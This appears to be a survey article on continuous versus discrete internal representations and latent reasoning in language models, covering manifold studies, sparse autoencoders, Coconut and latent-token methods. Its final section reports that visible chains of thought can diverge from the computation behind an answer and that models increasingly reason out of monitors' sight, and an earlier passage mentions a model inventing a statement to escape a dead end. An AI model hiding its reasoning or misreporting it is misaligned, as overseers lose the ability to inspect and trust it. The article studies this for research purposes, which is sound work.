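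Using a separate codebook for each quantity only works if something separates the quantities first. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) analyse hidden states that are sums of one vector per quantity, with the vectors for different quantities at right angles. They prove that codes close to the hidden states can't also be close to the vectors for one quantity alone, unless the other quantity's vector can be near zero. Each code therefore describes a combination of values, such as a particular age and a particular temperature. Adding several codes together, as Tamkin and colleagues' codebook models do, avoids this problem in principle, because each code can describe a different quantity.

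Letting the codes vary in strength helps even more, but the description is then no longer discrete. With ten codes spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, replacing a point on the circle with the nearest code causes an error of up to 0.31. Mixing the two nearest codes in the best proportion reduces the largest error to 0.05, which would take about 64 codes without mixing.

### Counting the characters in a line

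The most detailed study of such a quantity in a language model is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), first published in October 2025. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum width. The model has to compute the current line's length, the maximum length, and whether the next word will fit, all from tokens that don't give these lengths directly.

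In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line is 42 characters long so far and ends with "also called". If the text is about the element with atomic number 13, the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's hidden states from its early layers for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95 percent of the variance among these averages. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. Researchers call such a smooth curve or surface a manifold.

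The model stores the count along a curve in six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and all the vectors about equally long. Placing 150 clearly separated points on a straight line would require vectors of very different lengths, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A simple linear formula can still predict the count from the hidden state very well (R² = 0.985), even though the counts do not lie on a straight line.

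Several attention heads build the curve together, with five heads in the first layer contributing most of it. The output of each of these heads varies almost along a straight line. At the start of a line of text, a head attends to the preceding line break. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. This gives a rough token count, which the head in effect multiplies by an average length of about four characters and corrects if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Because the heads switch at different points in the line of text, the sum of their outputs is curved. The five heads together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

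Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the line breaks. For example, if both quantities lie on a circle with 2 degrees per character, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. A head that rotates all counts by 16 degrees aligns the two, so it attends most strongly to the line break when eight characters remain. The same rotation aligns a count of 72 with a width of 80. If the model stored both quantities along straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

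In Haiku, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors was at most about 0.25 before this step and nearly 1 after it. The vectors matched best when the count was slightly below the width. One such head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

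Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

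They could also mislead the model by inserting the string "@@" into the prompt. This disrupted its prediction of a line break, even though the line's length stayed the same. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly looked like code.

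This is strong evidence that the model computes with a position on a curve, but weaker evidence that it needs a continuous quantity, because a character count is always a whole number. A codebook with 150 codes (7.2 bits) could specify the count exactly.

### Features or a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the count through sparse features. Ten features each fire on a different part of the line, such as characters 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and features for later parts cover wider ranges. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. The researchers therefore regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, each complete apart from reconstruction error.

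The curve gives a shorter description than the features do. Explaining a head that compares count and width in terms of features requires listing how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. With ten of each, that would be 100 numbers per head, while the description using the curve needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax".

But they needed the features to find the curve. They had first trained probes without success, partly because they didn't know that the model tracks the current count and the line width separately. A curve is also useful only if one knows which quantity varies along it. They used features alone for steps that depend on meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum".

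The two descriptions are equivalent only if the features keep their strengths. If the ten features were either on or off and overlapped only with their neighbours, they could distinguish at most 19 stretches of the line, ten with one active feature and nine with two. Each stretch would average eight characters, so a guess in the middle would typically be wrong by at most four. That may be precise enough for the early layers, where the researchers' probes had a typical error of five characters. Later layers represent the count more precisely, and a model that is wrong by four characters will often break lines in the wrong place.

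### Colours, years and numbers

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), describes similar curves for other concepts. In an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, the names of colours form a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of the year form another. In GPT-2 small, a language model, the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

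Modell and colleagues also prove that distance along such a curve can be proportional to distance in the concept. Their main assumption is that the similarity between two nearby vectors depends only on how far apart the values they represent are. Under their assumptions, two dates 20 days apart are twice as far apart along the loop as two dates 10 days apart, however the loop bends. These results describe the shape of the vectors, but they don't test whether a model uses that shape.

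*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) includes such a test, but in a transformer with only two layers and one head per layer, trained from scratch. The prompt gives examples such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," and the network has to infer that it should add 4. For each number to be added, the researchers averaged the output of the second attention layer over 200 prompts. These averages, called task vectors, lay almost exactly on a straight line, ordered by the number added, with more than 99.9 percent of their variance in one direction. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest numbers made the network add a number in between, in proportion to the mixture. The intended answer was usually the network's first choice and almost always among its top three.

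The same study trained another small transformer to continue a path around a circle whose radius varied continuously from 1 to 4. The task vectors lay on a smooth curve, and mixing the vectors for the two extreme radii produced paths whose radius was closer to the intended intermediate value than to either extreme.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found number representations that fall between symbols and continuous quantities. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry all their information forward in one hidden state, to process up to 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. They located the part of the hidden state that holds the count and swapped it between sequences. If a network with three responses left receives a count of eight from another sequence, it should produce eight more.

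The swaps often worked, so the count behaves much like a variable in a program. But the failure rate rose gradually as the counts got larger and as the difference between the two counts grew. If each count were a fully separate symbol, one wouldn't expect errors to depend on that difference. Larger counts were also rarer in training, which may explain part of the pattern. Grant and colleagues also show that evidence without interventions can mislead. In one network, two neurons followed the count closely, but swapping their values produced the right behaviour only 40 percent of the time.

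The researchers' two-layer transformers had no running count to swap. They recalculated the answer from the earlier tokens at every step, so replacing the latest hidden state after the first layer left their behavior mostly unchanged. The finding of a graded count therefore applies to recurrent networks. Haiku does maintain a running count, but it has many more layers and performs a different task.

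### Whether sparse autoencoders find the curves

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders represent such curves usefully. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features accounts for the whole curve, with about as many features as the curve has dimensions. In tiling, each feature covers only part of the curve. In what they call dilution, an untidy form of tiling, many overlapping features are active and no small group is enough.

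They began with artificial 128-dimensional vectors, each the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Autoencoders with 512 features captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. When fewer features could be active, unrelated shapes had to share them, and when many more could be, the features became redundant.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on hidden states from layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Most had 32,768 or 65,536 features, with targets of 64, 128 or 256 active per token. The tests covered nine concepts, including 150 temperatures, 199 years and 420 combinations of a day and a time. For each concept, the researchers picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how much variance the chosen features explained together. The autoencoders preserved the curves but spread them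 across many features. On average, the explained variance levelled off only after well more features than the curve had dimensions.

Individual features often covered one part of a curve, such as a single day of the week. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on every tenth year and evidently represented the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. This resembles having two codebooks, with ten codes for the last digit and 20 for the decade. Together they can identify 200 years, which would take 200 codes in a single codebook.

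Features from different autoencoders matched poorly, although the positions they gave along a curve agreed well. For character counts, however, Gurnee and colleagues had found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the line in nearly the same way. They suspect that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the features develop. A loop such as the week has no starting point, so there may be many equally good ways to divide it.

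Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves afterwards by analysing which features tend to activate together and which exclude each other. The analysis grouped the features for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a previously unknown group that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. They describe the approach as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

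### What lies between two values

Someone who favours discrete concepts can accept all these curves and reply that enough codes can cover any of them, and that the model's behaviour may depend only on coarse values. If a model effectively distinguishes only a few values, moving a hidden state gradually from one to the next should barely affect its behaviour at first and then switch it. On the continuous view, each state along the way represents its own intermediate value.

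Gradual change in the output isn't enough to show whether a transformer represents a quantity continuously or discretely, because its arithmetic is smooth and nearly any gradual change to its input will change its probabilities gradually. This weakens an argument by Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. They scaled down how much each of four repetitions of "apple" counted in the attention calculation, then asked Llama 3-8B how many fruits there were. As they reduced the scale, the model's preferred answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1. They consider this incompatible with a discrete interpretation, but the answers are still whole numbers, and the model may be adding up contributions that the experimenters had reduced.

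Marro and colleagues also mixed the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and asked models for the mixture's most common colour. As the share of "bananas" increased, some models' answers changed from "red" to "green" near the middle, then to "yellow". The mixture may have a meaning of its own, as Marro and colleagues believe, or the models may have answered "green" just because both fruits can be green.

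In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested hidden states deeper inside a language model, Llama 3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states for each correct answer. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. The table shows how strongly distances between hidden states correlate with distances along the output curve.

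| Quantity | Measured along the curve | Measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the model's answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't consecutive, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day.

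This shows that the straight line is the wrong path, but it doesn't rule out a small number of codes. The researchers fitted the curve to every day's average, so the path from Monday to Thursday had to pass close to Tuesday and Wednesday. Seven codes in the right order would predict the same sequence. A stricter test would leave Wednesday out when fitting the curve and check whether the path still passes through Wednesday's average. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that this type of method needs labelled averages and a structure chosen in advance, and they propose an alternative that needs neither.

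The best evidence from a language model concerns the mean of a distribution, which has no natural steps. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the distribution, so it must have inferred the mean and the spread. The hidden states for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from 300 towards 700 produced predictions centred on 500 but much too widely spread. Moving it along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value.

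In an experiment similar to the test with a missing value, Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to recognise particular means. They found that they could construct a probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400, without training it on 350. There would be no reason to expect this if the model represented the means as separate symbols, since a probe for dogs can't be constructed from probes for cats and horses. The result shows that the model arranges neighbouring values systematically, but not how finely its later layers distinguish them.

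Coarse values could still be enough. Even the best estimate of a mean from 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100 is typically off by about 10. Twenty codes spaced 20 apart would cover the range from 300 to 700 with that precision. Arithmetic doesn't clearly require continuous values either, since McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for arithmetic problems with symbolic ones and the model lost little accuracy.

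None of these experiments measures how much rounding a position along a curve worsens the model's predictions. In Haiku, researchers could move each character count to the nearest of 10, 20 or 40 points on the curve and see how much worse the model predicts line breaks. If 20 points worked as well as all 150, a short list of codes could replace the count. If the loss kept falling as points were added up to 150, the model would be using every value on the curve.

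## Discrete and continuous steps in multi-step reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning reduces its hidden state to one token at every step and starts the next step from that token's embedding. This text, called a chain of thought, is a discrete intermediate state that people can read without special tools. Researchers have also trained models to pass vectors or learned codes between reasoning steps instead of words, which lets them compare discrete and continuous steps on the same problems.

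Written reasoning already meets the strictest standard of replacement in one respect. The model draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens through attention, but it can recompute all of those states from the text. If someone deleted them halfway through and ran the model over the prompt and the text so far, the model would continue with the same probabilities. The text is therefore a complete record of what passes from step to step, although its ordinary meaning may not explain what the model computes.

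### Words, vectors and learned tokens

Suppose a model has only two tokens, A with the embedding (1, 0) and B with (0, 1), and its final matrix uses the same two vectors. If its last hidden state is (0.8, 0.3), A gets a probability of 0.62 and B gets 0.38. In written reasoning, the model picks one token and passes its embedding, (1, 0) or (0, 1), to the next step. It could instead pass on a blended token, the average of the embeddings weighted by probability, which is (0.62, 0.38). It could pass on the hidden state itself, which researchers call a continuous thought. Or it could choose from a separate list of latent tokens, which have learned embeddings but no fixed meaning in English.

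*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) introduced continuous thoughts, which are vectors fed back into the model in place of written reasoning steps, with a method called Coconut. ConceptLM and CoCoMix also feed vectors back into a model, but to help it predict ordinary text. Coconut starts from a model trained on written solutions. In the next stage of training, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step. Later stages replace the first two steps, then the first three, until only the answer remains as text. The loss covers the remaining text but not the thoughts, so the model must learn what a thought should contain without direct supervision.

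Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, an artificial logic test. A ProsQA problem lists statements such as "Every dax is a wug", and the model must work out which of two categories something belongs to. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
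| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut clearly beats written reasoning on ProsQA, but almost all of this gain comes from gradually removing the written steps during training. Identical filler tokens, which carry no information from one step to the next, do nearly as well as continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts give accuracy ten points higher than filler does. Accuracy is still nine points lower than with written steps, though Coconut averages 8 steps instead of 25.

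Hao and colleagues also looked for signs that a thought can represent several possible next steps at once. In one problem, they made the model write out the next step after its first thought, and it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After the second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which belongs to a different branch. If the first thought had represented only "lempus", the model would have had to backtrack to reach "rorpus".

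### A search that keeps every branch

The theoretical case for continuous thoughts rests on this ability to postpone a choice. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied graph reachability, the problem of determining whether one node can be reached from another by following arrows. Their prompt lists the arrows, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable.

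Take the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→E, and ask whether A leads to F or to G. A model that writes one node at a time might follow A, B and D to a dead end, then have to go back and try C. A continuous thought can contain every node reached so far:

start: A

thought 1: (A + B + C) ÷ √3

thought 2: (A + B + C + D + E) ÷ √5

thought 3: (A + B + C + D + E + F) ÷ √6

Each letter stands for the node's embedding, and the division keeps the length at 1. The third thought has a dot product of 0.41 with F and 0 with G, so the answer is F.

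Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out this search. The first layer copies each arrow's start and end nodes to a marker token that follows it. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the arrows that start at nodes it contains, and adds the nodes they point to. An MLP then removes weak traces of other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

The number of thoughts needed is about the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its nodes and is always less than the number of nodes, n. The best known construction with written tokens and a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps. A graph with 100 nodes would therefore need at most about 100 thoughts, compared with on the order of 10,000 written tokens. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues list such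 a proof as future work.

The construction also fixes a maximum input length in advance and assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Large language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so they couldn't use this exact scheme for their whole vocabulary.

The thoughts in this proof are vectors, but they act as lists of on-off features. Each node is either present or absent, all present nodes have the same weight, and the MLP restores this pattern after every step. With seven nodes, a thought can carry up to seven bits, while a single written node carries at most 2.8. The proof shows the advantage of passing on more information per step. A discrete step could hold the same set of nodes if it selected several codes at once.

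Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. It solved almost all of them with continuous thoughts, compared with about 75 percent with written steps. A 12-layer transformer using written steps solved 83 percent. The continuous thoughts were most similar to nodes at the edge of the search, even though the training solutions showed only the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified version of the network. During training, how strongly the network follows individual arrows stays bounded, so it doesn't commit to one branch too early.

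The search narrowed as it went on. At the first step, arrows from reachable nodes got an average attention score of 2.12, and other arrows got 0.04. By the fourth step, arrows from reachable nodes averaged 0.29 and other arrows 0.12, while arrows on the correct path got 2.23.

### Whether language models use the blend

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested in three settings whether models hold several options at once. In the first, ordinary language models with no extra training received blended tokens during their reasoning. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the researchers replaced a blended token with its most probable component and compared the hidden states produced by the two inputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.996.

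But most of these blends were already close to a single token. Their average entropy was about that of a two-token mixture in which one token has 95 or 96 percent of the weight. When the model was less certain, the alternatives were often punctuation marks or prepositions, not different ways of solving the problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave equal mixtures of random tokens to a smaller model, Pythia-1B. Its predictions became much more certain in the last layers, which didn't happen in an untrained copy. They conclude that next-token training teaches a model to settle on one token. However, a random mixture has no sensible continuation, so this test is weaker evidence about blends of plausible next steps.

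In the second setting, they trained existing language models with Coconut on ProsQA and then removed the continuous thoughts. GPT-2 scored 99.0 percent with or without them, and three other models lost at most one point. The final answer was already the most likely category at the first thought. The models evidently learned to find the answer while reading the question, which fits Hao and colleagues' strong results with filler tokens. Written reasoning also performs better here than the original comparison suggests, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 98.3 percent with it.

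The thoughts mattered only in the third setting, which used small networks trained from scratch. Without them, a two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. That is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the candidates, probably because training had taught the network to name an earlier node after fewer thoughts. The fall therefore overstates how much the answer depends on the thoughts. The thoughts' contents are better evidence, because they gave substantial probability to both the correct next node and its wrong neighbours.

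Width mattered more than depth in these networks, as the theory suggests. Of two networks with about 15 million parameters each, one with two layers and a width of 768 numbers scored 96.0 percent, and one with 12 layers and a width of 320 scored 72.4 percent.

Butt and colleagues trained larger language models to use blended tokens through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no example solutions. Reinforcement learning requires random variation so that the model can try different lines of reasoning. Sampling provides this variation in written reasoning, but a blended token is determined by what came before. They therefore added random noise to each blend, which let them train on chains of hundreds of steps.

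Training with blends and ordinary training generally led to similar accuracy across models and datasets. Llama 3.2-3B, trained on the MATH problem set, scored 44.5 percent on MATH-500, a test of 500 such problems, after training with blends and 49.1 percent after ordinary training. Training with blends did better when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. In the Llama experiment, at least one attempt was right for 82.2 percent of problems after training with blends and 78.7 percent after ordinary training. The figure was 82.0 percent before either kind of training, so the blends mainly preserved a variety of answers that ordinary training reduced.

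The benefits may come more from the noise than from the blending. Butt and colleagues also tried noisy tokens that were almost pure single tokens, and the benefits were much the same. Regardless of how they trained a model, it generally did best when it then reasoned in ordinary discrete tokens. Continuous steps were therefore useful for training, but the models did not need them to solve problems.

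### Continuous steps tied to words

Some recent methods get better results by giving each continuous step a target made from written reasoning. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) divides a written solution into short pieces, such as two tokens each. An added encoder turns each piece into probabilities over the vocabulary, which define a blended token. Training requires the model to write the rest of the solution from these blends. The model then learns to produce the probabilities itself.

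A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.8 percent on four sets of simpler mathematics problems with 10 blended steps, compared with 53.8 percent with 57 written steps. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only half a point. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.8 to 79.8 percent on MATH-500, with reasoning 3.6 times shorter.

The 7-billion-parameter comparison limited reasoning to about 4,000 tokens, which probably exaggerates this last gain. Written solutions to AIME 2024 competition problems averaged 4,016 tokens, so the limit must have cut off most of them, and it probably cut off some MATH-500 solutions too. The results on the simpler problems are better evidence that blends can match words while taking fewer steps. Deng and colleagues also found that raw hidden states did much worse than blends, scoring 67.8 percent on MATH-500. Staying close to the word embeddings seems to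 help a model trained on words as input.

In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) make the link to words explicit. Their targets also mix several tokens, but each position in the written piece has its own weight. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, "5 + 5" becomes a mixture with 5/7 on "5" and 2/7 on "+". Only the first and third positions add up to 5/7, so the order can be recovered. With equal weights, "5 + 5" and "5 5 +" would give the same mixture. They prove that recovery always works if no two different sets of positions have the same total weight.

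This shows that a continuous vector can hold discrete contents exactly. But the guarantee applies to the target, which the model has to match closely. If each weight is half the one before, the tenth token has less than 0.1 percent of the total, so a small error could erase it. Suleymanzade and colleagues report that MUX beat the other latent methods in all 32 mathematical comparisons.

*SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasoning steps readable. The model reads two written tokens fused into one vector and predicts the next two. A small added network predicts the second token, and if its confidence is too low, the model goes back to processing one token at a time. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.0 percent with ordinary reasoning and 81.0 percent with this method, while the average number of steps fell from 539 to 335. When the model always processed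 tokens in pairs, it scored 72.4 percent.

### Reasoning in learned discrete tokens

Discrete Latent Reasoning, the method in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replaces written reasoning with a much shorter sequence of learned codes. To make the codes, software first renders a written solution of up to 2,048 tokens as a square image up to 1,024 pixels wide. The encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text in images, compresses the image into at most 256 vectors. Vector quantization then replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codes. A decoder learns to recover the original text from the codes, which helps the codes keep information about the words.

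The language model gets the 10,000 codes as additional tokens in its vocabulary and learns to use them in three stages:

1. The model stays frozen while small added matrices learn to translate the codes into embeddings that help it predict the matching text.
2. The model learns to read a problem, write a sequence of codes and then write the answer in words.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. It also rewards codes that the decoder can turn into text from which a separate language model gets the right answer.

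The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

| Test | Answer only | Latent tokens | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 86.3 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| SVAMP | 69.4 | 72.3 | 82.9 |
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 62.2 | 83.1 |
| GSM-Hard | 9.2 | 19.3 | 52.3 |
| Average | 48.1 | 62.9 | 79.2 |

The model got about half the benefit of written reasoning with a twentieth of the steps, using an average of 5.4 latent tokens instead of 105.1 written ones. On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.0 percent with 30 latent tokens and 69.4 percent with 311 written ones.

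Limited capacity may explain part of the gap. At 13.3 bits per code, the seven codes used for a typical GSM-Hard problem carry at most 93 bits, and a single seven-digit number can take 23 of them. The model can still look up numbers in the question, but it has little room to store large intermediate results.

Discrete Latent Reasoning did much better than the continuous methods it was compared with, but that doesn't settle which kind of step is better. Coconut was a weak competitor, averaging 31.6 percent, far below a model that answered without reasoning. Deng and colleagues' method, which wasn't included, scored 52.4 percent with 5.6 blended steps, using Llama 3.2-1B on the same four tests. Discrete Latent Reasoning scored 51.3 percent with 5.2 codes. The two experiments differ in their training details, but their results show no large advantage for either discrete or continuous steps.

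The researchers call their latent tokens interpretable because the decoder can translate them into text. Their evidence is example translations, which are only partly accurate. One changes "Eliza" to "Ethan", and another changes metres to miles, though its calculation is correct.

The translation fails more seriously on a problem about a lemon tree. The tree costs $90 and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and the question is when it becomes profitable. The translation multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135, then multiplies that by 12. The model still gives the correct answer, one year. The researchers attribute the wrong numbers to noise in the decoding, but the translated calculation can't have produced the answer.

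The reward for translatable codes also does not guarantee a faithful translation. The language model that checks a translation also receives the original question, so it can sometimes find the answer without useful information from the codes. A plausible translation, like a plausible English description of a hidden state, may come partly from what the decoder has learned about such texts. A stronger test would replace the code for one intermediate result with the code for another and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

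### Training, errors and speed

Discrete steps are easier to train than continuous ones. When a solution consists of known tokens, whether words or codes, each position has a correct next token, and the model can learn from all positions at once. Coconut has to compute each continuous thought before it can start the next, so a solution with six thoughts takes seven sequential passes through the network. Discrete tokens also have probabilities that ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust directly. Reinforcement learning raised Discrete Latent Reasoning's average from 56.9 to 62.9 percent.

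Deng, Suleymanzade and their colleagues also give continuous steps targets, but they make those targets from written reasoning. Even Coconut learns by gradually replacing written solutions with continuous steps. So far, training continuous reasoning depends heavily on discrete reasoning.

Choosing a discrete token can also remove small errors. If a step should pass on (1, 0) but the model computes (0.95, 0.04), picking the nearest token restores the exact value, while a continuous step passes on the error. Discrete Latent Reasoning argues that such errors accumulate in continuous methods, but infers this from those methods' lower accuracy and does not measure it. The MLP in Zhu and colleagues' construction removes such errors by rounding every thought.

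Rounding to a token doesn't help if the model picks the wrong one. Hao and colleagues show a model that reasoned in writing, reached a dead end, and then invented a statement to get out. A continuous thought can avoid this by keeping other paths open, at least in networks that learn to do so. A model that reasons in writing can also go back and correct itself, but that takes more steps.

Each word, blend, continuous thought or latent token takes roughly one pass through the network, so a method makes the model answer faster only if it uses fewer of these steps. Butt and colleagues' blends replace words one for one, so they don't shorten the reasoning. The other methods save steps by fitting more of the reasoning into each one, and both discrete codes and vectors can do this.

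### How much the visible text leaves out

Written reasoning is much easier to inspect than the alternatives. A person can read a step, change it and let the model continue from the edited text. But Hao and colleagues cite research showing that a model can write one line of reasoning while its answer depends on another. Their filler tokens are an extreme case, because the visible text contains nothing about the problem but the hidden states still allow extra computation.

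The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.
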